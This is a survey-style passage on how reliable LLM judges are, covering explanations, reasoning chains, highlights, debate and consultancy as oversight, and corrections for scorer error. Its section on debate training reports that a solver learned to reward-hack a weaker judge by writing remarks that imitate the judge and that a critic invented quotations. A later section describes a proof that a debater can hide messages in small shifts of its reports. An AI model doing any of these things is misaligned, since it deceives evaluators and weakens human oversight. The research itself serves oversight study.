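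Consistency is a weaker property than accuracy. When two of a judge's verdicts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, so an inconsistency of .364 means that at least 18% of the verdicts are wrong. But consistent verdicts can also be wrong. A judge that always picks the longer answer never contradicts itself, whichever answer comes first, and ranks any set of answers without cycles, but it can be wrong most of the time.

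Feng and colleagues argue that their measures track accuracy, since the more inconsistent judges also made more errors on questions with known labels (a Spearman correlation of .89 across the thirteen judges). But this correlation compares different judges, so it doesn't show that a given judge becomes more accurate when a change of prompt makes it more consistent. Writing an explanation might lead the judge to apply the same bad preference every time. A direct test would run both prompts on labelled pairs and compare the errors.

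### Explanations written to fit a verdict

An explanation written before the verdict can inform it, but won't necessarily. The judge may lean towards one answer from the start, because of a label or a confident tone, and then write reasons for it.

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) changed a cue that should not matter and kept the texts the same. In most of their experiments, the judge compared two paraphrases of one summary, both written by the same language model. One was labeled as coming from an LLM and the other from an older summarization method. The researchers first showed the labels the wrong way round and then corrected them. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters changed their verdict after the correction in 76% to 85% of cases. When the verdict stayed the same, changing the labels still changed the explanations considerably.

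In the proposed remedy, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary, and supports every note with a quotation or a reference to the exact passage. It gives no verdict at this stage. The notes are then final, and the judge scores each criterion from them alone. The sum of the scores decides the verdict. With this procedure, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed when the labels changed.

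Much of that stability comes from ties. Judges using the procedure called 82% to 94% of near-identical pairs a tie, while judges with an ordinary prompt almost never did. This is an improvement, because a tie is the right verdict on two paraphrases of one text. But a judge that called every pair a tie would score perfectly on this test, and the experiment did not measure whether the procedure helps a judge find a real difference. Tapwal and colleagues describe resistance to irrelevant cues as necessary for a reliable explanation, but do not claim it is sufficient.

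Naming the criteria in the prompt did not stop the judge from preferring padded summaries. When the researchers padded one summary with redundant text, 4% to 11% of verdicts shifted towards it under an ordinary prompt, 9% to 14% under a prompt that listed the four criteria, and at most 2% under Proof-Before-Preference. A confident tone had similar effects. The judge may have mistaken padding for completeness, which was one of the listed criteria. The output format is another possible reason. The criteria prompt, as printed in the paper, asks for the verdict before the explanation, so what the judge wrote about the criteria could not affect the verdict.

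Final notes have a cost of their own, since a judge that keeps to them can't penalize an error that they leave out.

### The tested model's justification

When an evaluation scores only the tested model's answer, the reasoning given with it serves as an artifact, because the judge reads that reasoning to assess the answer. This artifact is unusual because it comes from the same model as the answer and nearly always supports it.

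In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had judges assess answers with and without the tested model's reasoning. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of their own. The effects were strongest on Natural Questions, a dataset of short factual questions, where Qwen3-32B answered 35.6% of a sample of 500 correctly. Without the reasoning, a Qwen3-8B judge replied "certain" to 63.8% of the answers and agreed with the truth 54.6% of the time. With the reasoning, it replied "certain" to 93.6%, and its agreement fell to 41.2%.

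The paper reports both types of error as shares of all answers, which makes it possible to work out how the judges treated right and wrong answers separately. Each cell gives the percentage without the reasoning and then with it, all on Natural Questions:

| Judge | Answers by | Agreement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | 54.6 → 41.2 | 76 → 99 | 57 → 91 | 59 → 54 |
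| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-8B | 63.4 → 76.2 | 91 → 75 | 45 → 23 | 73 → 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-8B | 75.8 → 84.0 | 91 → 56 | 29 → 8 | 81 → 74 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.0 → 51.6 | 94 → 97 | 17 → 87 | 88 → 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.0 → 55.8 | 92 → 78 | 12 → 63 | 90 → 57 |

The first row is close to pure persuasion. The Qwen3-8B judge accepted more right answers, but it accepted still more of the wrong ones.

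Tu and colleagues conclude from results like those in the second and third rows that strong judges can use the reasoning as evidence. The separate rates for right and wrong answers support this only weakly. Only 23.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right, so a judge that rejected everything would reach 76.8% agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became much stricter when it saw the reasoning and rejected nearly half of the right answers. This raised its agreement, because most of the answers were wrong, but lowered its balanced accuracy. DeepSeek-V3.1 did improve, by about 3 points.

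The reasoning could give a careful judge grounds to doubt a wrong answer. Asked when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B answered 1958. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that some sources give 1957, the reference answer, before settling on 1958 as the accepted date.

Strong judges also did badly in the last two rows. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers when it saw only the answers, and 87% when it also saw the reasoning. The paper attributes this to reasoning that looks plausible and well organized even when the answer is wrong. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are no longer leading models, and judges that reason before they decide may be harder to mislead, but the models that write the justifications have improved too.

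The same leniency can look like an improvement on easy questions. Qwen3-32B correctly answered 95.8% of a sample from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. When the Qwen3-8B judge was shown Qwen3-32B's reasoning, its agreement rose from 81.6% to 95.6%, but it accepted every wrong answer. A judge that accepted every answer would have reached 95.8%. On 140 harder mathematics problems, half of them with wrong answers, showing the reasoning lowered the judge's agreement from 67.9% to 57.9%.

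In a further experiment, the researchers left the answers unchanged but added four true, irrelevant sentences to the reasoning, including one stating that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. When the sentences came at the start, the Qwen3-8B judge's pass rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0%, and GPT-4o's from 48.6% to 18.4%. When they came at the end, the rates fell much less, to 86.0% and 39.2%. The sentences contain no information about whether the answer is right, so the judges must have been reacting partly to how smoothly the reasoning read.

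### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

A justification could be useful even when the answer is wrong, if it lets the reader see the mistake. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call this *error verifiability*. They first have a rater judge each answer without its justification and sort the answers into four groups. A wrong answer goes into one group if the rater accepted it and another if the rater rejected it, and right answers are split in the same way. Next, a rater judges the answers with their justifications. The measure is the average accuracy over the four groups:

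v_bal = (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP) / 4

where FP stands for wrong answers that the rater had first accepted, TN for wrong answers it had rejected, FN for right answers it had rejected, and TP for right answers it had accepted. Each group has the same weight, so a rater that accepts everything scores only 0.5, as it would on balanced accuracy.

The first verdicts are all wrong in two groups and all right in the other two, so with equal weights they average exactly 0.5. The second verdicts can score above 0.5 even if the justifications have no effect. For example, if a rater ignores the justifications and is right at random 80% of the time on any answer, its second verdicts would be 80% right in every group, giving a v_bal of 0.8. Comparing the score with a second round of verdicts on the bare answers would separate the effect of the justifications from the effect of rating again.

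In a small experiment with people, justifications did not help. Nineteen undergraduates each judged eight answers to competition mathematics problems without a justification and eight with one. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference of four verdicts out of 152. For LLM raters that had to answer immediately, justifications raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%, but the first figure is artificially low because the researchers chose problems that these raters would get wrong about half the time. With 256 tokens to think and no justification, the same raters reached 85.0%. With both, they reached 90.8%, so the justifications probably gave them some information.

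The errors of more accurate models were often less verifiable. Zhu and colleagues compared seven models on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. OLMo2-7B was 56.3% accurate with a v_bal of .654, while DeepSeek-V3 was 83.3% accurate with a v_bal of .563. The difference comes from the wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that raters had correctly rejected at first, they still rejected 84.4% after reading OLMo2-7B's justifications, but only 27.5% after reading DeepSeek-V3's. Some of that drop may come from the procedure, which let raters think before the first verdict but not before the second, though it was the same for both models. A strong model's remaining mistakes are also likely to be harder ones, so its style of justification may not be the cause. The pattern has exceptions, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which on the competition problems was 90.3% accurate and had the highest v_bal of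 the seven models (.833).

Comparing training stages of a single model avoids some of these difficulties. After the first round of fine-tuning, Tulu 3.1 8B's justifications on GSM8K let raters catch 71.7% of the errors they had missed when they saw only the answer. After the next stage, which trained the model on preferences between pairs of responses, its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 82.2%, but raters caught only 60.2% of the errors they had missed. The researchers suggest that preference training makes the justifications of wrong answers more fluent and removes signs of a mistake.

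Changing only the style did not fix this. Numbered steps, formal wording, shorter text and expressions of doubt added to the model's least confident answers all had small and inconsistent effects. Adding information from outside the justification did help. For mathematics, a model compared the response with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to show where they disagreed, which raised v_bal by .024 to .083. For factual questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked each claim in the justification, and the rewritten version included a note beside each claim that Claude had marked false or could not verify, which raised v_bal by .026 to .086. The second method depends on a much stronger checker than the model under test, so its results are closer to an upper bound than to realized performance.

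### Arguments for and against an answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether arguments can sway people on common-sense questions, which they can answer without help. The study used 100 questions from two benchmarks, Social IQA and CommonsenseQA. For each question, GPT-4o argued both for and against the plausibility of the correct answer and of one wrong answer. People and 17 language models then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The arguments added no facts to the situation and only described circumstances in which the answer would be more or less likely.

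Favourable arguments raised people's ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point but lowered their ratings of correct answers, by 0.26 points on one benchmark and 0.44 on the other. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for an obvious answer makes people question whether it is obvious. The ratings without arguments came from different raters in an earlier study, so differences between the groups may also have contributed. The language models rated both correct and wrong answers higher when they saw a favourable argument.

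For an evaluation, what matters most is the distance between the correct answer and the wrong one. Every type of argument reduced it. The table shows the average rating of the correct answers minus the average rating of the wrong ones:

| Raters | No argument | For | Against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Social IQA | 1.77 | 1.03 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| People, CommonsenseQA | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
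| OpenAI models, Social IQA | 1.72 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| OpenAI models, CommonsenseQA | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.27 |

Correct answers still received higher ratings on average, so a judge picking the better of two answers would often still be right. A judge that accepts answers above a fixed rating would make more mistakes. Showing the judge arguments for both sides did not restore the original gap in ratings, although neither argument was written as a reply to the other, as it would be in a debate.

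### Highlighted passages

A highlight saves the reader from searching a long text. Its main risk is that the reader stops looking elsewhere, so it is not necessarily safer than a rationale, even though it contains no argument.

An early experiment of this kind used FactCCX, a model from *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* by Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019). FactCCX decides whether a summary sentence agrees with its source article, and highlights the relevant passage in the article along with any error it finds in the sentence. Crowdworkers who checked summaries with these highlights were about a fifth faster than those without them, and agreed with one another more often. Neither result shows that they were more accurate. Annotators would also agree more if a highlight led them all to the same wrong passage, and so to the same mistake.

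*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) also measured accuracy. HoT stands for Highlighted Chain of Thought, a prompt that makes a model repeat the question with tags around the key facts and then tag the same facts wherever its answer uses them. The reader sees the tagged facts in matching colours in the question and the answer. The tested model produces these highlights, whereas FactCCX was a separate checker.

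The researchers recruited 63 students to check answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw ten answers, either all with highlights or all without, and had two minutes for each.

| | Highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Students right when the model was right | 84.48% | 78.82% |
| Students right when the model was wrong | 54.83% | 72.21% |

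Highlights made the students faster and more trusting. They accepted 6 percentage points more of the right answers and 17 points more of the wrong ones, so their balanced accuracy fell from 75.5% to 69.7%. This is probably because the colours show where the answer uses a fact from the question, and an answer can copy every number correctly but still multiply where it should add. Highlighting the correct numbers then makes the wrong answer look well supported, even though the mistake is elsewhere.

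Whether highlights help overall depends on how often the model is right. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two cases with the formula

P = Mc·Hc + (1 − Mc)·Hi

where P is the reader's accuracy over a whole set of answers, Mc is the model's accuracy, Hc is the reader's accuracy on the model's correct answers, and Hi is the reader's accuracy on its incorrect ones. With the measured values, this gives

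with highlights: P = 0.8448·Mc + 0.5483·(1 − Mc)

without highlights: P = 0.7882·Mc + 0.7221·(1 − Mc)

Highlights gain 0.0566 on each correct answer and lose 0.1738 on each incorrect one. The two balance when Mc = 0.1738 / (0.0566 + 0.1738) = 0.754, so highlights do harm if the model is less than about 75.4% accurate:

| Model accuracy | Reader with highlights | Reader without highlights |
|---|---|---|
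| 60% | 72.6% | 76.2% |
| 75.4% | 77.2% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 78.2% |

The calculation assumes that the model is equally accurate in both conditions, but the HoT prompt also improved the models' answers, by about 2.6 points on average for arithmetic and for reading and question answering. Counting that gain in favour of highlights lowers the break-even point to about 72%. Both break-even points are far above the tested models' accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where none got more than 44% right.

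Above the break-even point, a higher P can still come with more missed errors. For example, if a model that is 90% accurate gives 1,000 answers, readers with highlights wrongly reject about 140 of the 900 correct ones, compared with 191 for readers without highlights. But they accept 45 of the 100 wrong answers instead of 28. Someone who accepted all 1,000 without reading them would have a higher P than either group. Since the purpose of checking is to catch errors, a formula that weights both kinds of mistake equally will tend to make highlights look better than they are.

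The readers' accuracies may also change with the setting. Half the answers the students saw were wrong, and people who rarely see errors are likely to become less watchful. The loss of accuracy on wrong answers is also more certain than the gain on right ones. If the two groups of students were about the same size, the loss is roughly 2.6 times its standard error, while the gain is smaller than its standard error and could be chance. If the gain is really zero, highlights lower the reader's accuracy for any model that makes mistakes.

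## Debate transcripts as evidence for a weaker judge

Some judges lack the source text, expertise or time to find errors in an answer themselves, so they depend on models that argue about it. The students who checked answers with and without highlights, by contrast, could have found the errors on their own with enough care.

Suppose the judge of the Harwick summary cannot read the article and has to rely on an artifact instead. The artifact could be the transcript of a debate, or of a consultancy, in which one model argues for a verdict and answers questions. It could also be a *single critique*, in which a second model examines the summary once and tells the judge whether it is accurate and why. If a consultant defends the summary, the judge will probably learn about the wrong month only by asking about it, whereas an opposing debater has an incentive to point it out.

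Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that the proposal works only if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### The floor, the ceiling and the gap between them

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without knowing how the same judge does alone. The *floor* is the accuracy of a judge who sees only the question and the candidate answers. The usual ceiling is the accuracy of the same judge with the full text. The *share of the gap recovered* is

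g = (A − F) / (C − F)

where A is the judge's accuracy with the transcript, F is the floor and C is the ceiling. If a judge is right 50% of the time alone, 90% with the text and 70% after a debate, the debate has recovered half of the gap. A transcript that makes the judge worse gives a negative g.

The full text replaces the transcript instead of improving it, so it is not an oracle artifact. Accuracy with the full text isn't always a ceiling either, since a judge can miss the decisive sentence in a long text, and a good transcript may quote it. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) shows this effect. Fourteen freelance writers read stories of about 5,000 words, argued for either the right answer or a tempting wrong answer to questions about each story, and picked one to three short passages as evidence. Then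 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with the whole story to choose between the two answers. Those who also saw the selected passages were more accurate than those who had only the story, but adding the written arguments did not help further.

The value of g is unstable when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. With a floor of 85% and a ceiling of 90%, one percentage point of accuracy is 20% of the gap. Some tasks, such as mathematics problems, have no hidden text, so researchers must choose a different ceiling. Shares of the gap measured against different ceilings are not comparable.

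### Debates about a hidden story

The arguments in the 90-second experiment did not respond to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports a follow-up that added rebuttals, used the best 16 of 32 judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. With the story and the selected passages but no arguments, the judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time and abstained on the rest. They were right 72.8% of the time with arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. The differences were not significant. These judges could already see the story and the best evidence, so the experiment measured only what arguments add.

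Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. Nineteen people, twelve of them from New York University's debate team, served as both judges and debaters. The questions came from QuALITY, the same collection of long stories, and the judge chose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and the software marked the quotations as genuine. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a significant difference (p = .04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

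The difference between human and AI consultants comes mostly from how often they deceived the judge when arguing for the wrong answer. People did so 40% of the time and GPT-4 only 13%. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that as debaters become more skilled, debate becomes more accurate and consultancy becomes less accurate. Their evidence is weak, because neither protocol's accuracy differed significantly between GPT-4 and people.

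*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* tested the idea with debaters of a wider range of skill. The researchers made debaters more persuasive by sampling up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a model rated most convincing. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, because persuasion helped the side with the right answer more than its opponent. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate.

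The table combines the main results of the two studies. All figures are percentages.

| Who judged whom | Floor | Consultancy | Debate | Ceiling | Gap recovered by consultancy | Gap recovered by debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people | 50 | 74 | 84 | 92.5 | 56 | 80 |
| People judging GPT-4 | 50 | 80 | 78 | 92.5 | 71 | 66 |
| LLMs judging GPT-4 Turbo | 48 | 54 | 76 | 92.5 | 13 | 63 |
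| People judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60 | 78 | 88 | 89 | 62 | 97 |

The 50% floor in the first two rows is assumed because judges nearly always began with no preference. Only the LLM ceiling comes from judges in the same experiment who read the full text. For the first two rows, Michael and colleagues estimated the ceiling by asking debaters how often the official answer was wrong or arguable. The 89% in the last row is the accuracy of earlier annotators who had unlimited time. The researchers then kept only questions that all these annotators had answered correctly, so they regard 89% as a lower bound. With a ceiling of 100%, the share recovered by debate in that row would fall from 97% to 70%.

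Reading debates by GPT-4 Turbo raised accuracy by 28 points for both people and LLMs. People were 12 points more accurate than LLMs after reading the debates, but they were also 12 points more accurate without any transcript, so the gap isn't evidence that they judged the debates better. Consultancy helped people more than LLMs, adding 18 points for people and only 6 for LLMs.

These results depend on verified quotations. In the GPT-4 Turbo debates, a tool compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches, and judges were told to trust only those. If a debater quotes "until March" from the Harwick article, the judge can be sure the words are there. Without the tool, the opponent could invent a sentence that says "until May", and a judge who cannot read the article could not tell which was real. The tool checks only the wording, so a debater can still quote a real sentence out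 of context, although the opponent can then quote the context. When human judges chose the wrong answer after a debate, the most common reason was that the debater defending the right answer had made a weak case, usually by choosing quotations poorly.

### Assigned and open roles

In these experiments, the researchers used the answer key to pair the right answer with a wrong one and assigned a debater to each. The judge therefore always had a right answer to choose and a debater defending it. This makes the transcript partly an oracle artifact, because it was made with knowledge of the right answer. A deployed system could assign debaters to two candidate answers without knowing which is right, but nobody could guarantee that either is.

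The answer key affects consultancy even more. The consultant argues for the wrong answer exactly half the time, which Michael and colleagues describe as a worst case. In practice, a model usually argues for the answer it has chosen. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that consultancy resembles the usual situation after deployment, where a person reviews one model's answer.

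In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared assigned roles with *open roles*, where the model argues for its own answer. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each and had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate before four judges. Three tasks had an article that only the debaters could read. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

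With assigned roles, debate beat consultancy on every type of task. On tasks with a hidden article, debate also beat the floor for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, but all four judges did best when they could read the article themselves. On text tasks without a hidden article, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly, made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0, and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging copies of itself.

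To study open roles, Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini Pro 1.5 each question directly and kept only the consultancies in which it had argued for its answer. Its answers were correct on 88% of the questions with an article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the image questions. In the debates, they tracked whether the judge sided with the debater arguing for that answer. They reused existing transcripts, so the model never chose a side during a debate.

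Consultancy judges were usually right when the model had chosen the right answer but did badly when it had chosen the wrong one. Debate made judges slightly less accurate in the first case and much more accurate in the second. On questions with an article, overall accuracy was higher with consultancy because the model had usually chosen correctly.

A hypothetical case shows how this happens. Suppose that after a debate the judge is right 90% of the time when the model is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. With balanced assignments, the judge's accuracy is 70%. If the model is right nine times in ten, the two rates have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, as in the calculation for highlights, and accuracy rises to 86%. Someone who always trusted the model would be right 90% of the time. The second row adds an invented consultancy that makes the judge more trusting:

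| | Right when the model is right | Right when the model is wrong | Balanced assignments | Model right nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge after a debate | 90% | 50% | 70% | 86% |
| Judge after a consultancy | 97% | 15% | 56% | 89% |
| Always trust the model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 90% |

The order of the three rows reverses between the last two columns. With these rates, the judge of the debate is more accurate than blind trust only if the model is right less than 83% of the time. Above that point, the judge can still be useful if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. For example, if the model gets 90 of 100 answers right, the judge rejects 9 of those and 5 of the 10 wrong ones, so 94% of the accepted answers are right instead of 90%.

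The calculation assumes that the judge catches wrong answers equally often whether the model chose them or the experimenters assigned them. Kenton and colleagues found that judges of consultancies did worse on wrong answers the model had chosen. They suggest this is because the questions a model gets wrong are harder than average. Results from balanced assignments may therefore overstate how well a judge catches a model's real mistakes.

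### A single critique as a reward label

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a strong model writes its own solution to a programming problem or a grid puzzle instead of being assigned an answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model, which can see the problem and the solution, then labels the solution correct or incorrect. Developers can use such labels as rewards in training. The paper scores the labels by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. In the baseline, called consultancy, the strong model defends its solution without a critic.

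The table shows the change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate. For a sample of the judge's correct verdicts, the last two columns show how often the judge did its own checking instead of summarizing the arguments.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change, in points | Checked, consultancy | Checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
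| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge kept checking after the critic joined. Debate reduced these judges' acceptance rate for incorrect solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique. These results support the study's two conditions, but the study derived both conditions from the same five pairs, and the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

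Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the three pairs that benefited, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement gave the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique therefore works about as well as a full debate and takes less compute.

After reading the critique, these judges also had macro-F1 scores within 3 points of the critic's. An evaluator who trusts the critic could therefore use its verdict without a judge. A separate judge is useful when the critic might mislead, for example because it is rewarded for winning.

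### Training against a judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, whose reward was the share of votes against the solution.

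Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising after its accuracy had begun to fall. The solver had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is called *reward hacking*. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of the solver's solutions contained remarks written as if by the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the solver's accuracy remained near its peak.

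Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when the answer key was used as the reward. Debate therefore recovered 45% of the gap between the other two training methods. This share is not comparable with those from the story debates, because both ends of the gap are training results and 45% of it is only 2.1 points. The more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse, because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training at the right time.

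The critic can also learn to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50 to 150 words, which also leave less room to explain a subtle error. Prompting the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect. The critic was rewarded only for votes against the solution, and late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

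In another experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to 50 words. The critic then routinely invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. When the solver could reply, accuracy recovered nearly to the level the stronger judge reached without a reply. Rebuttals may therefore matter more when the debaters have been trained to persuade and the judge checks little for itself.

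Even an honest critic has trouble convincing such a judge. When the researchers used the answer key to reward a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it became accurate. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent or too hard to persuade for better critiques to make much difference.

### People and weaker models as judges

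Carro and colleagues compared people and LLMs as judges of debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The debates covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life, and involved no hidden text. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. The study had 507 human participants across five conditions, and about half of them began with a false general belief about their topic.

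The table compares the human results given earlier with those of five commercial models that had no prompt telling them what to believe. The last column shows the share of the gap recovered, with 100% as the ceiling.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 37% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% |
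| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −43% |

Only the gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss was not (p = .068). Three small open models also became less accurate, and the drop was significant for one of them, Gemma 3 4B, whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

The contrast between people and models is partly due to their different starting accuracies. GPT-5.2 gained a third as many points as people did, but it recovered a larger share of its gap. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has far more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. If a debate leads it to abandon one right answer in ten, it loses 8.5 points, which is more than the 7.5 it would gain by correcting half of its mistakes.

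People, by contrast, started below chance. The debates changed their minds in the right direction but did not make them reliable judges. Replacing every first answer with a coin flip would have raised their expected accuracy to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged these debates, so the final accuracy of 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points and is not clearly better than chance.

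Carro and colleagues got better results by combining people's verdicts. When groups voted after reading a debate, their accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Discussing the debate with other people added nothing. No method of combining LLM judges produced a significant gain from debate, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

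### Truthful debaters can still mislead

Even if debaters tell the truth and the judge reaches the right verdict, the transcript can mislead the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. Many true facts would show that the bridge is unsafe, and the debater can choose and order them to suggest poor maintenance as well.

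Holland and colleagues prove a version of this for a mathematical model of debate. One debater reports a probability at each step of a long computation, and the opponent can challenge any report that is too far off. Suppose the debater encodes a hidden message by shifting each report up or down by a small amount Δ. If Δ is small enough, no single report is worth challenging and the verdict hardly changes. But the information the transcript can reveal about the message grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until little is left to reveal. A shift of 0.01 is hard to notice in one report, but over 10,000 steps Δ²T reaches 1.

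Their partial remedy is to let the opponent also challenge the average deviation over the last W steps. A constant shift does not average out, so the smallest shift the opponent can expose shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. Averaging over 100 steps exposes shifts a tenth the size of those a single step can expose, but the judge has to examine more of the computation.

The proof concerns how much a transcript reveals, and Holland and colleagues did not test whether real judges form false beliefs. Debates with LLMs usually have about three rounds, not thousands of steps, although one well-chosen fact can suggest far more than a 0.01 shift in a probability. The effect is harmless if an evaluation uses only the verdict, but it matters if engineers also read the transcript to decide what to repair. The opponent had no reason to dispute the maintenance story, because winning the debate did not depend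 on it.

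## Measuring and correcting a pipeline with human labels

An engineer cannot tell from a pipeline's own scores which step to repair. That takes labels from people, who can usually label only a sample, and there are four kinds of label to choose from. For a pipeline that extracts and verifies claims, they are:

| Label | What people do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Artifact quality | Compare the claims with the text and list what they leave out | Distortion and coverage |
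| Scorer on good artifacts | Check the verdicts on claims that people wrote | The verifier under ideal conditions |
| Scorer on generated artifacts | Check the verdicts on claims that the extractor wrote | The verifier in use |
| Final verdict | Judge the text itself, without seeing the claims | The error of the whole pipeline |

Labels on human-written claims are the easiest to find, because public datasets contain many of them, but they can't replace labels on generated claims. Extracted claims can lose context that a person would have kept, such as the name of the bridge, and the verifier may then reject a true claim. Generated text can also work better than human-written text, as it did when QAEval's clumsy generated questions ranked systems better than an expert's.

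Evaluators need human labels on the final verdict as well as on the generated claims. If the model silently corrects an error in the text when it generates a claim, the verifier correctly accepts the claim, but the pipeline misjudges the text. Labels on the final verdict catch such errors but don't show which step caused them. If people label both artifact quality and the final verdict on the same random sample, an evaluator can calculate all three quantities in a·s + (1 − a)·l.

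### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

If the scorer's error rates are known, simple algebra removes their effect from a reported score. Let p be the true share of correct claims, s the scorer's sensitivity (no longer its overall accuracy) and c its specificity. The scorer accepts a share s of the true claims and a share 1 − c of the false ones, so the reported rate is

q = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c) = p(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

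Solving for p gives

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. In the two-text example, the verifier has s = 0.95 and c = 0.80. Using the reported rates to one more digit, the formula gives (0.7965 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 79.5% for text A and (0.8558 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 87.4% for text B. These are the true shares among the extracted claims. They differ from the 80% and 90% in the texts because the formula corrects only the verifier's error, not the extractor's.

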